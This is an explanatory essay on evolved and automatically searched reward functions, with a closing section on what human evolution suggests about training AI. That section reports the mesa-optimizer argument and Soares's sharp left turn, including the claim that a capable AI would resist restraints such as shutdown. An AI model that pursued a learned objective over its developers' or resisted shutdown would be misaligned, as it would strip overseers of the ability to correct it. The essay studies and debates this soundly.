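REvolve keeps several groups of reward programs. GPT-4 either changes one term in a program or combines terms from two programs. People then watch pairs of short videos and choose the better behaviour, and the Elo rating system, developed for chess, turns their choices into fitness scores. When new evaluators compared the final driving policies, REvolve was rated 1,575, a version of Eureka that also used human feedback 1,499, and an expert-written reward 1,397. A human driver was rated 1,586. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means that people would prefer its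 driving about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers ran each search only twice because of the cost.

In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to automatic task scores but gave the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious improvements, and the Evolver combines successful programs. All three work from a pool of the five best programs so far. In the second round, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates, and by the fifth round it writes none.

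Chang and colleagues tested R2E on 14 robot tasks. For six of them, they report an average on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task score alone and 1 is the result of training on the experts' reward. R2E averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent, a rival system that uses tree search, and 1.46 for Eureka. More than half of R2E's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward worked so badly that R2E scored about 8.1. Without that task, R2E still leads, but by much less, averaging 1.36 compared with 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.13 for Eureka.

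### What selection adds, and what the model already knows

Ma and colleagues found that a language model wrote better rewards with evolution than by producing only first drafts. They compared 32 first drafts with two rounds of 16, in which the second round revised the best program from the first.

In a similar comparison from the R2E experiments, one round of 16 programs led to a 39 per cent success rate on a task where two robot hands handle a pen. Five rounds of four programs each, 20 in all, led to 60 per cent. Five rounds also did better on the other two tasks in that experiment. Selecting and revising programs therefore seems to help more than writing a few extra ones.

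Unlike natural mutation, however, revision in these systems is guided by information about why the parent's reward succeeded or failed. When Ma and colleagues removed the record of how each reward term had changed during training, Eureka's average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

GPT-4 also starts with a great deal of human knowledge. In every environment, at least one of its 16 first drafts ran without errors. In the robot-hand example, it rewarded the fingertips for being close to the object, which random changes to a program might take a very long time to discover. Ma and colleagues think GPT-4's training data probably contained little about these tasks, because they were publicly released around or after the date the data ends. That makes it less likely that GPT-4 was copying known answers, but its training data would still have covered robots, physics and reward design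 in general.

Eureka could also start from a reward written by an expert. On every task tested, the resulting reward was better than both the expert's and the one Eureka produced without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

These systems are good evidence that an outer loop can improve rewards for complicated robots with only 80 to 400 candidates. They are much weaker evidence about how animals' reward functions evolved, because natural selection worked without a language model's knowledge.

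### Trying the rewards elsewhere

The main results for Eureka and R2E come from agents doing the same task used to select the reward. A reward that gets a robot hand to turn a pen could depend on details of that hand or task. Two experiments tested rewards outside the setting in which they were selected.

Ma and colleagues first evolved a reward for turning a pen to random orientations. They then used it for pen spinning, in which the hand has to move the pen through a repeating sequence of orientations. The reward worked in the new task only for an agent that had already learned to turn the pen. That agent spun the pen many times in a row, while an agent that started from scratch with the same reward couldn't complete a single cycle.

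Hazra and colleagues ran a clearer test of transfer. They froze their best driving reward and trained new agents from scratch in two new environments. One had a different landscape and marked lanes but similar traffic, and the other had more cars, which were actively manoeuvring. The table shows the average number of steps the car drove before the episode ended.

| Reward or driver | New landscape (maximum 1,500) | Heavier traffic (maximum 1,000) |
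|---|---|---|
| Expert-written reward | 710 | 71 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 |
| Human driver | 1,500 | 1,000 |

REvolve's reward carried over better than the others in both environments. But in heavier traffic, its agents lasted less than a seventh of the full episode. The gap looks much smaller on the researchers' overall driving score, where REvolve scored 0.68 and the human driver 0.75. They suggest the agent's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the reward may not be to blame, because an agent can't learn to avoid cars it doesn't detect, whatever the reward.

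Both experiments changed the task or the surroundings but kept the same kind of body. Neither gave the agents a way to tamper with the reward, such as Metoyer's reset button.

### Evolving rewards without a task

All these searches start with some idea of success, whether a task score or people's preferences. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) removes that requirement. It evolves a population of pairs, each with a reward program and a policy trained on it, and tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its own policy gets the highest score on its reward and beats random actions.

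For example, suppose one policy has learned to sort cards and another to make arithmetic patterns. If the second policy sorts better than the first, the sorting pair dies out. A reward that gives 1 for every action also fails, because random actions earn just as much. The rule therefore favours rewards that teach a skill a learner can master in the available time, whether or not that skill is useful.

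One language model, the Planner, uses all these scores to choose parents and suggest new directions. Another, the Mutator, writes the new reward programs. In a small card world, the system produced rewards for putting cards in ascending order, collecting three of a kind, and placing two matching cards on either side of a different one. In a simulation of a running animal, it produced rewards for crawling, jumping on the spot and galloping backwards.

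Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions, using three random seeds in each of four environments. One version had no Planner and used the Mutator to vary surviving rewards, and the other wrote each new reward independently. They measured diversity by how differently the policies in a population scored across its rewards. By the end, Habitats' diversity was about 1.8 times that of the version without a Planner and 2.5 times that of independent generation.

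This advantage is partly built in, because the Planner receives the diversity measure and instructions to explore more when diversity is low, while the other versions have no such guidance. Each method's diversity is also measured using its own rewards, so the scores don't share a common scale. The behaviours are also less surprising than they seem, because the language models' instructions for the running animal list "running backward" as an example of an interesting objective, and those for the card world mention arranging cards in patterns and matching values.

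The researchers then tested whether the results of evolution would help with ten card tasks that they had fixed in advance and kept out of the search. They froze 15 trained policies from each final population and trained a new agent to choose which policy should act at each step. They compared this agent with one that learned each task from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win. After 10,000 episodes, the new agent's win rate was 0.617 with policies from Habitats, 0.533 with policies from the version without a Planner, and 0.467 with policies from independent generation.

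The difference between the first two is less than one task in ten. After 5,000 episodes, the version without a Planner was slightly ahead, at 0.483 against 0.467. Several of the unseen tasks, including sorting, matching three cards and making a card sandwich, also closely resemble evolved rewards. The comparison also leaves out the training done during evolution, which took 300,000 episodes for the 15 policies, not counting the ones that died out. The library therefore saves training time only if it is reused on many tasks.

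The new agents reuse the library of policies and learn from the new task's reward which policy to choose. The evolved rewards have no further role. The experiment supports evolving rewards as a way to build a varied set of skills, but it doesn't test whether the rewards themselves transfer.

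## Why inherit a reward and learn the behaviour

Habitats kept the policies its agents had learned, and the rewards used to train them were no longer needed. Natural selection could similarly make digging innate in rats if digging in loose soil has led them to food for thousands of generations. No rat would then need to learn it from reward. Animals inherit rewards anyway, and the usual explanation is that evolution and learning work at different speeds.

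### The argument from timescales

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of offspring. This signal provides only one result per lifetime, which doesn't show which of a rat's decisions helped, and the next result comes a generation later. Learning, by contrast, uses feedback from every step and can change behaviour within seconds.

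Selection can't keep up with anything that changes every few generations, because the world will have changed again by the time a suitable gene has spread. Learning can keep up, but relearning something that never changes wastes time and may be dangerous. So animals should inherit what stays constant and learn what varies. Barto made this argument about food, whose smell stays constant while its location varies.

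This argument favours inheriting anything constant, including behaviour. To conclude that animals should inherit a reward and learn the behaviour, we must also assume that the things worth having change more slowly than the ways of getting them.

Some invented figures show how much depends on that premise. Suppose one rat is born knowing how to get food. It earns 100 over its life if the world has not changed since selection built the behaviour, and 0 if it has, which happens with probability p. A second rat inherits only a liking for the smell of grain. Learning costs it 30, so it earns 70, unless the smell no longer leads to food, which happens with probability q. The inherited behaviour does better on average when

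100(1 − p) > 70(1 − q)

With q at 0.1, the inherited reward earns 63. The inherited behaviour earns 80 if p is 0.2 but only 50 if p is 0.5, and the two earn the same at p = 0.37. If the smell changes as often as the behaviour stops working, p equals q and the inherited behaviour always earns more, however unstable the world is. The inherited reward can therefore do better only if its cue is more reliable than the behaviour.

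A longer life also favours inheriting the reward. If a full life is worth 1,000 and learning still reduces that by 30, inheriting the reward yields 873 on average, and inheriting the behaviour does better only if p is below about 0.13. This fits Zador's observation that most of what insects and other short-lived animals do is innate.

Averages can mislead if a change affects the whole population at once, because a generation that earns nothing leaves no descendants. At p = 0.2 the inherited behaviour has the higher average, but a lineage with it first earns nothing, on average, in the fifth generation, compared with the tenth for a lineage with the inherited reward. The lineage with the inherited reward is therefore likely to last longer, even though it earns less in a typical generation.

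### What kind of change favours learning

Zador compares two species that perform equally well as adults. One reaches 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth, and the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. The second could outcompete the first only if learning eventually made it better.

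Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the cost of a slow start into a formula. If c(t) is the share of tasks that an animal gets right at time t, its chance of being alive changes by

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p is the chance of survival, and α sets how dangerous mistakes are. If α = 0.1, an animal that gets 98 per cent right throughout a month of 30 daily steps has about a 94 per cent chance of surviving the month, while one that improves steadily from 50 to 98 per cent has about a 45 per cent chance. In Shuvaev and colleagues' own simulation, animals with good innate performance took several dozen generations to replace those that had to learn everything. But the task never changed, so learners had no way to make up for their slow start. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why young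 mammals are helpless for so long.

A 1991 model by the biologist David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime. Learning helps when the world differs between generations but stays fairly steady within each lifetime. If the world also changes unpredictably from day to day, past experience doesn't predict what will work, and learning is as useless as an outdated instinct. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this kind of model on fruit flies over 30 generations, varying how reliable the flies' experience was and how predictable the best action was. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it.

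These models and experiments compare learning with not learning, but they don't compare an inherited reward with an inherited behaviour. Observations of animals often don't show which of the two was inherited either. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. They therefore didn't learn this from their foster mothers, but they might have inherited either a digging routine or a liking for burrows of a certain shape. A mouse with the routine should get its first burrow right, while one with only the liking should need practice.

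### How learned behaviour can become innate

In 1896 the psychologist James Baldwin proposed that a behaviour animals learn in one era may become innate in a later one, without any learned information passing into the genes. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built the best-known simulation of this process, called the Baldwin effect, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

Their organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and a separate gene controls each one. A gene can make its connection present, make it absent, or leave it as a switch for the organism to set during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements improves fitness. Getting 19 connections right improves fitness no more than getting none right, so evolution without learning can only try arrangements at random.

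Learning changes this because the organism can set its switches at random on each trial and stop when it finds the good arrangement. Suppose ten of its genes are correct and the other ten are switches. Each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so an organism that lives for 1,000 trials has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding. If correct genes replace two of the switches, the chance per trial rises to 1 in 256 and success within a lifetime is almost certain. Each correct gene gives an advantage by itself, so selection can accumulate them one at a time. A wrong gene still rules out success, because learning can't undo it.

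In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution with learning found the good network after far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Even if a population without learning produced an organism with all 20 genes correct, that organism would usually mate with one that lacked them, and their offspring would inherit a useless mixture. With learning, offspring that inherit some correct genes and some switches that learning can set can still succeed.

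The second stage of the Baldwin effect depends on learning having drawbacks. An organism born with the right connections avoids them, so in an unchanging world selection gradually replaces connections set by learning with ones fixed by genes. Downing (2001), in *Reinforced Genetic Programming*, observed this with evolving programs that steered an agent through mazes. The programs could specify a move or leave a choice among several moves to Q-learning. In several runs, broad choices became more common at first, then narrower ones replaced them as the good moves became fixed in the programs. Trying bad moves lowered an agent's fitness, so programs that left less to learning did better.

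Learning can also slow evolution, because it shields inferior genes from selection. Two animals that end up equally good after a little practice have nearly the same fitness, even if one was born much better. Giles Mayley called this the hiding effect in *Guiding or Hiding* (1997). It also appears in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. An organism with two switches left needs only four trials on average to set them. Replacing those switches with correct genes saves so few trials that there was very little selection for it.

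Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the problem would be without learning. Hinton and Nowlan chose a single spike of fitness as an extreme case, and they say the Baldwin effect is of little interest if a series of small improvements can solve real problems. Selection alone would then make steady progress, and shielding could only slow it.

Hinton and Nowlan bring reward into their simulation by assuming, in a footnote, that the organism can recognise the good network when it finds it. Without this ability the organism would go on changing its switches, so the ability must evolve before the Baldwin effect can begin. They suggest that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors had to learn to reach.

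If so, an inherited reward may be an early stage in the evolution of an inherited behaviour. In a stable world, the behaviour could become innate and the reward could then decay, as may have happened over the long run in Ackley and Littman's simulated population. A reward should last where some part of the behaviour keeps changing, for example when the route to the grain differs from barn to barn.

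### What fits in a genome

Another argument for inheriting rewards is that the genome is too small to hold much else. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with more than 1,000 connections each. Zador calculates that identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too small. *Lost in translation* uses a more conservative estimate of one bit per connection, and the genome is still about 17,000 times too small.

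Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, so its genome could easily list all the connections between them. For a large brain, the genome has to encode general wiring rules instead, and experience can supply some of the detail. A short rule can produce a complicated result. One of Zador's examples, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", takes one line to state, but the resulting network may have millions of connections.

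That rule is in effect a reward function and an instruction to learn. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about people. He compares a reward to a line of computer code and notes that a thousand such lines take up little space. If evolution mainly supplied rewards, it would be less puzzling that such a small genome can build an intelligent brain.

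But the bottleneck rules out only a complete list of connections, not innate behaviour, which can also come from a short rule. Shuvaev and colleagues showed this by training a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a label made of binary digits. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so it can specify every connection without storing a list.

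A network that recognises handwritten digits has 636,010 parameters and, when fully trained, gets about 98 per cent of digits right. A genome with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a network that got 94 per cent right before any training. A genome 1,038 times smaller than the network produced one that got 79 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For the video game BeamRider, a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network still produced excellent play from the first episode.

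These results show that compact genomes for skilled behaviour exist, but not that natural selection would find them. Shuvaev and colleagues repeatedly trained the large network and then adjusted the genome to match what it had learned. They acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian inheritance, which is biologically unrealistic. The connections an animal acquires during its life are not encoded in the genes it passes on.

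A compact genome can also help when the world changes, which weakens the case for inheriting a reward instead. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah learned to run. With ordinary networks, it often moved forward in odd ways, such as gliding on its back, while with networks from a genome 4.9 times smaller, it ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50 per cent, both kinds of network did badly at first, but those from the genome recovered much faster. But in another experiment, a genome selected for recognising digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and learning was slightly slower than from random connections.

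Whether evolution favours inherited rewards or inherited behaviours depends on how much of the solution stays the same across generations, as in the argument from timescales. Genome size doesn't determine this, since rewards and behaviours can both be compact.

### Rewarding what genes cannot detect

An inherited reward needs an input that the animal can detect before it has learned anything. Sugar is an easy case, because a receptor on the tongue responds to it. Friendship and social status are much harder to reward innately. Each person learns who their friends are and what counts as status where they live, and no gene can specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent those things.

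In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes a solution proposed by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and learns about the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It produces reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

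The steering subsystem has its own sensory detectors. The superior colliculus, a visual area outside the cortex, can detect faces, movement and some threats without learning what they are. These detectors are crude. One might trigger a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, but it can't respond to the word "spider".

Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect the two subsystems by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose one predicts flinching and receives input from cells that represent spiders and cells that represent the kitchen. Both inputs start with a weight of 0. After each event, the circuit adds half of its prediction error to the weight of every active input.

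A child sees a spider in the kitchen and flinches. The prediction was 0 and the outcome is 1, so the weights for spiders and kitchens both rise to 0.5. Later she enters the kitchen and there is no spider. The prediction is 0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the weight for kitchens falls to 0.25. When she flinches at a spider in the garden, the weight for spiders rises to 0.75. With enough experience, the weight for spiders approaches 1 and the weight for kitchens approaches 0. The circuit has learned which cells represent spiders, although no gene specified where those cells would be. If somebody then tells her there is a spider on her back, the same cells become active and the circuit predicts a flinch.

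In this simple version, the link between the word and the flinch would soon disappear, because hearing about spiders is usually not followed by a spider, and each false alarm would lower the link's weight. Byrnes adds a closed loop, outlined in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation*, in which the steering subsystem also responds to the predictions. If it sometimes accepts a prediction and reacts accordingly, the prediction comes true and the link can survive.

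Songbirds provide evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone reports that some of the young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and that these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Although the genes can't specify the older bird's song, they can specify a reward for matching whatever song the young bird has memorised. This is strong evidence that the detector problem has solutions, but weaker evidence for Byrnes's solution, because a reward for matching a memory doesn't require a large set of circuits that predict innate reactions.

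Marblestone also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a learning system can repeat a few kinds of cell many times, while a system full of specific rewards needs many kinds. But these regions also control reflexes and other innate behaviours, which need specific wiring. The survey suggests that selection built a lot of detail into these regions, but it doesn't show how much of that detail produces rewards.

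Friendship and status are still the hard cases. Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. But he says in *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain like AGI* that he doesn't have good answers about which reward function would produce a desire for revenge, a sense of fairness, or a wish to spend time with the popular children. He is optimistic that answers exist, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sketches some. For now, his theory explains how an innate reaction could become attached to a learned concept, but not which innate reactions would be enough to produce friendship.

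### Do evolved rewards explain how quickly people learn?

People need much less data to learn than large language models do. In his interview with Patel, published in December 2025, Marblestone says his hunch is that rewards and other training signals are an important part of the reason. Machine-learning researchers usually train a network on one simple objective, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone thinks evolution built many specific objectives for different parts of the brain and turned them on at different ages. For example, a baby drawn first to faces, then to voices and eye contact, would be learning in an order that had worked for its ancestors.

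The searches for artificial rewards give this idea some support. A good reward can determine whether an agent learns quickly or not at all, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' world of keys and boxes. But those agents acted on small grids and learned from rewards selected for the same kind of grid, conditions very different from those in which a child learns to talk.

Patel suggests that artificial networks may instead lack a good way of representing sights and sounds, and so miss connections between ideas. Marblestone accepts that this is possible and says that nobody can yet distinguish between the two explanations, because neuroscientists don't know which learning algorithm the brain uses or how its areas are connected.

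Zador also attributes the abilities of young animals to evolution, but he emphasises innate wiring over rewards. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, and young rats form a map of their surroundings on their first trip out of the nest. In his view, such wiring lets animals learn very rapidly. The preference for faces also fits Marblestone's account, since an innate face detector could reward looking at them. The rats' map is harder to explain by reward, because it appears as soon as they start to explore.

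Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments provide a little evidence against the idea that inherited connections make learning faster. On a set of colour photographs, networks built from a genome started at 76 per cent correct instead of 10 per cent, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Yet when the researchers moved only the lowest layers to a new task, reading house numbers, the layers built from the genome did speed up learning. Both tests used labelled pictures and no rewards, so they can't show whether rewards would have helped more.

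A direct test of Marblestone's hunch would compare two learners with the same network and the same experience, one trained on a single simple objective and the other on a varied set of rewards. The test would also need rewards that don't contain the answers. No child could have inherited a reward for each correct English sentence, for example, even though it would speed up learning English.

### Other things an outer loop can pass on

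Besides a finished behaviour or a reward, the outer loop can pass on starting weights (as in MAML), a network that adapts without changing its weights (as in RL²), or the rule for updating the weights.

A recurrent network can learn without changing its weights by carrying information forward in its activity. Suppose food stays in one of two corners for several days at a time. A very simple network stores one number, m, and goes left when m is positive and right when it is negative. After each visit, it updates m using two fixed weights, 0.5 and 1. It halves m, then adds 1 if the outcome of the visit suggests that the food is on the left, or subtracts 1 if it suggests the right. A meal on the left takes m from 0 to 1, so the network goes left again. If that corner is then empty, m becomes 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, and the network switches to the right.

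*Learning and evolution* describes networks of this kind that Yamauchi and Beer evolved in 1995. The networks appeared to learn from reinforcement although their connection weights were fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) argue that this kind of fast learning depends on slow learning beforehand. Over many related tasks, the slow process builds in assumptions that let the network draw the right conclusion from very little experience. In the example, the assumption is that food tends to stay where it was. If the food changed corners every day, the same network would look in the wrong place after every meal.

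Such a network may not need a reward as a teaching signal during its life. Food can be one more input, and the outer loop determines how the network responds to it. The network is therefore an alternative to an inherited reward, but like other inherited policies, it can fail when the agent's body changes, as Zheng and colleagues found with RL².

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) searched for the learning rule itself. In Q-learning, people wrote the formula that corrects the agent's estimates. Oh and colleagues replaced such formulas with a network that receives the agent's experience and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. They trained this network on the combined experience of a population of agents in many environments.

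The discovered rule outperformed all existing rules on the Atari benchmark, a standard set of video games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on difficult benchmarks that were not used in the search. It transferred more broadly than Metoyer's drives, which were tested on one new task that also had keys and doors. A learning rule can be more general than a reward because it contains nothing about keys, doors or grain.

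For the same reason, an inherited learning rule can't replace a reward. Oh and colleagues' agents still learned from each game's score, and the rule only determined how they used it. A rat that inherited an excellent learning rule would still need something to make eating grain count for more than walking past it.

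## Arguments from human evolution to the training of AI systems

Companies that train AI systems usually use a reward or some other training score to make some outcomes count for more than others. Many writers on AI safety have looked to human evolution for evidence about whether the trained system will pursue what the score measures. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, eat for pleasure and rarely think about how common their genes are. If selection for reproduction produced minds that pursue other things, training an AI system on one objective might also produce a system that pursues something else.

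### The premises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the argument in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the process that selects a system the base optimizer. The base objective is the measure it uses to select. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. The resulting network may also be an optimizer, if it searches through possible plans for one that does well by some objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. A bottle cap serves a purpose, keeping water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

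The argument first needs training to produce networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues think this is more likely in varied environments, and they offer a toy model. Training has a total effort P to spend, and the agent will face N situations that each need a different policy. Effort spent on preparing policies in advance has to be divided among all N situations, but an agent that can search brings its full ability x to each one. If building that ability costs f(x), training does best with the x that maximises

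(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, if P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best x is 1 for two situations and 10 for twenty. In the second case, building the ability to search uses all the effort.

The second premise is that a network's good performance in training doesn't show which objective it has. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will do equally well in training, but a maze with blue doors would separate them. Gradient descent adjusts the network based on its behavior, so it doesn't directly favor one objective over the other.

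This has the same form as the optimal reward problem. However, Singh and colleagues could read their best-performing reward function from a list of numbers, whereas a network's objective, if it has one, is spread across its weights.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a substitute objective can be easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. Samuelson and Swinkels give a similar explanation of why people want food for its own sake. Both explanations depend on limits to what people could know, since early humans had no way to find out about DNA. A language model can read about how developers train language models, so it may be able to learn its training objective, although knowing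 the objective would not necessarily lead the model to adopt it.

The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals for people to depart from. It acknowledges, however, that the argument doesn't need evolution to have goals, because fitness can stand for a training score that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen, but they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

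### Two gaps

The human example contains two gaps, one of which is between fitness and the inherited reward. Sex is rewarding whether or not it leads to a child, so a couple who use contraception can have the reward without the offspring.

What a learner comes to want can also differ from what it would be rewarded for. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the example of cocaine. His reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but he has not learned to want it. He says that a theory of reinforcement learning which predicts that he wants it must be wrong.

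Engineers may write a reward that differs from what they want, a problem described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy). Reward functions often combine things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the reward for half-open boxes was a means to food. In a world full of empty boxes, it could keep a hungry animal opening boxes for life. Even if engineers write exactly the reward they want, the agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied that reward in training.

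Which gap the human example illustrates depends on what natural selection is supposed to correspond to. Hubinger and colleagues compare selection with gradient descent. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) compares it with the engineers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.)

| In human history | In Hubinger and colleagues' comparison | In Byrnes's comparison |
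|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who write the code |
| Fitness | The training score | What the engineers want |
| Inherited rewards | The objective inside the trained network | The reward function in the code |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the network does after training | Training |

In the first comparison, contraception illustrates the risk that a network might learn something unintended even from a correct score. In the second, it illustrates the risk of writing the wrong reward, and what a network learns from that reward corresponds to what a person learns in childhood.

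### Is natural selection like training?

Byrnes rejects the first comparison because he expects people to design the learning algorithm of an AGI themselves. Engineers who wanted a machine that flaps its wings studied birds and aerodynamics, built something and improved it, rather than breeding generations of candidates. He thinks automated search is best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of computation to run and rest on a few simple principles.

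He supported this in 2021 by observing that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. That evidence is now weaker, because Oh and colleagues' successful learning rule came from an automated search. But people still chose the networks, games and scores used in that search, and evolution had no such help.

The worry remains when engineers take evolution's place, as Byrnes illustrates with a story in his later essay. A designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a capable learning algorithm and sensible rewards, including a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Some people dislike the hunger she gave them so much that they take drugs to suppress it.

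Ev chose every reward herself but still couldn't predict what people would do, because they had invented options that did not exist in her tests. Byrnes expects the designers of an AGI to be surprised in the same way. He says the largest difference between them and Ev is that she was away for 100,000 years. Developers can watch a system, inspect its workings and correct it. How much this helps depends on whether they can keep up with what the system is doing.

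Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, raises a different objection to the comparison, that ancient and modern human lives are separate training runs. In machine learning, a system misgeneralises when it learns in one environment and then behaves badly in another. People in a modern city have learned there since birth, and were not trained as hunter-gatherers in ancient Africa and then moved.

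This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence about a trained network. Modern life is in effect a transfer test like those that researchers have run on artificial rewards, in which new learners receive an old reward in a new environment. It shows that rewards which used to lead to offspring can stop doing so. This is evidence about the first gap, but it leaves open how a policy that has stopped learning will behave in a new environment. The distinction is less sharp for an AI system that keeps learning after its release, since it would resemble both a person growing up and a trained policy.

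### Abilities that outrun goals

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will rapidly extend far beyond its training, but that the good behaviour its developers saw in training will not. He calls this the sharp left turn.

His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. A system that reasons badly about physics or business will make mistakes, and correcting them improves its reasoning in general. Nothing similar pushes its goals towards what the developers want, because it can pursue almost any goal with accurate beliefs. People reached the moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers. But when they became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex in order to increase it, and they invented condoms, which prevent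 pregnancy.

Soares also thinks that a more capable system will have reasons to resist the restraints its developers trained into it, such as allowing itself to be shut down, since it can achieve little once it is off. A commenter on his essay questions how soon this would happen. The commenter argues that accurate thinking and determined pursuit of goals may share a logical structure, but so do matter and energy. Someone who knew that before the industrial revolution might have predicted that abundant energy would soon let people create matter in bulk, and would have been wrong, because doing so takes an enormous amount of energy. An AI system could likewise become an excellent scientist long before it pursued any goal single-mindedly enough to resist those restraints.

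Pope disputes the historical premise that a general gain in intelligence caused the leap in human abilities, and attributes the leap to culture instead. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. In other animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes.

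Developers of AI systems put most of their computation into training a single large model. They don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design, so Pope sees no comparable store of wasted learning that a new system could suddenly begin to use. He allows for rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt than the human leap.

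Byrnes replies that people must do more than pass on ideas. They also have to judge which ideas make sense, drop the others and build on what is left. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In January 2025, he judged that the models then publicly available could not do this to any significant degree, but he expected later ones to manage it. Each discovery would then give a system options its developers had not considered when they trained it.

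This reply seems right to me as far as goals are concerned, whatever caused the human leap.

Pope's account of culture explains why the change was so fast, but ice cream and contraception would have let people get reward without increasing their fitness even if they had taken ten times as long to invent. In AI training, a slower change would mainly give developers more time to notice the problem.

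### Did humans fail by evolution's measure?

The argument also assumes that human evolution went wrong in some sense. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, considers it a great success. Measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we should find ruins left by intelligent animals that died out, and nobody has found any.

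Commenters on the essay answer that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. For example, a gene could give its carriers 5 per cent more children than their neighbours, while each new carrier slightly lowers the number of children everybody has. The gene would spread through the whole species while the species shrank. By this relative measure, most people pass up obvious opportunities, since otherwise, Byrnes remarks, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

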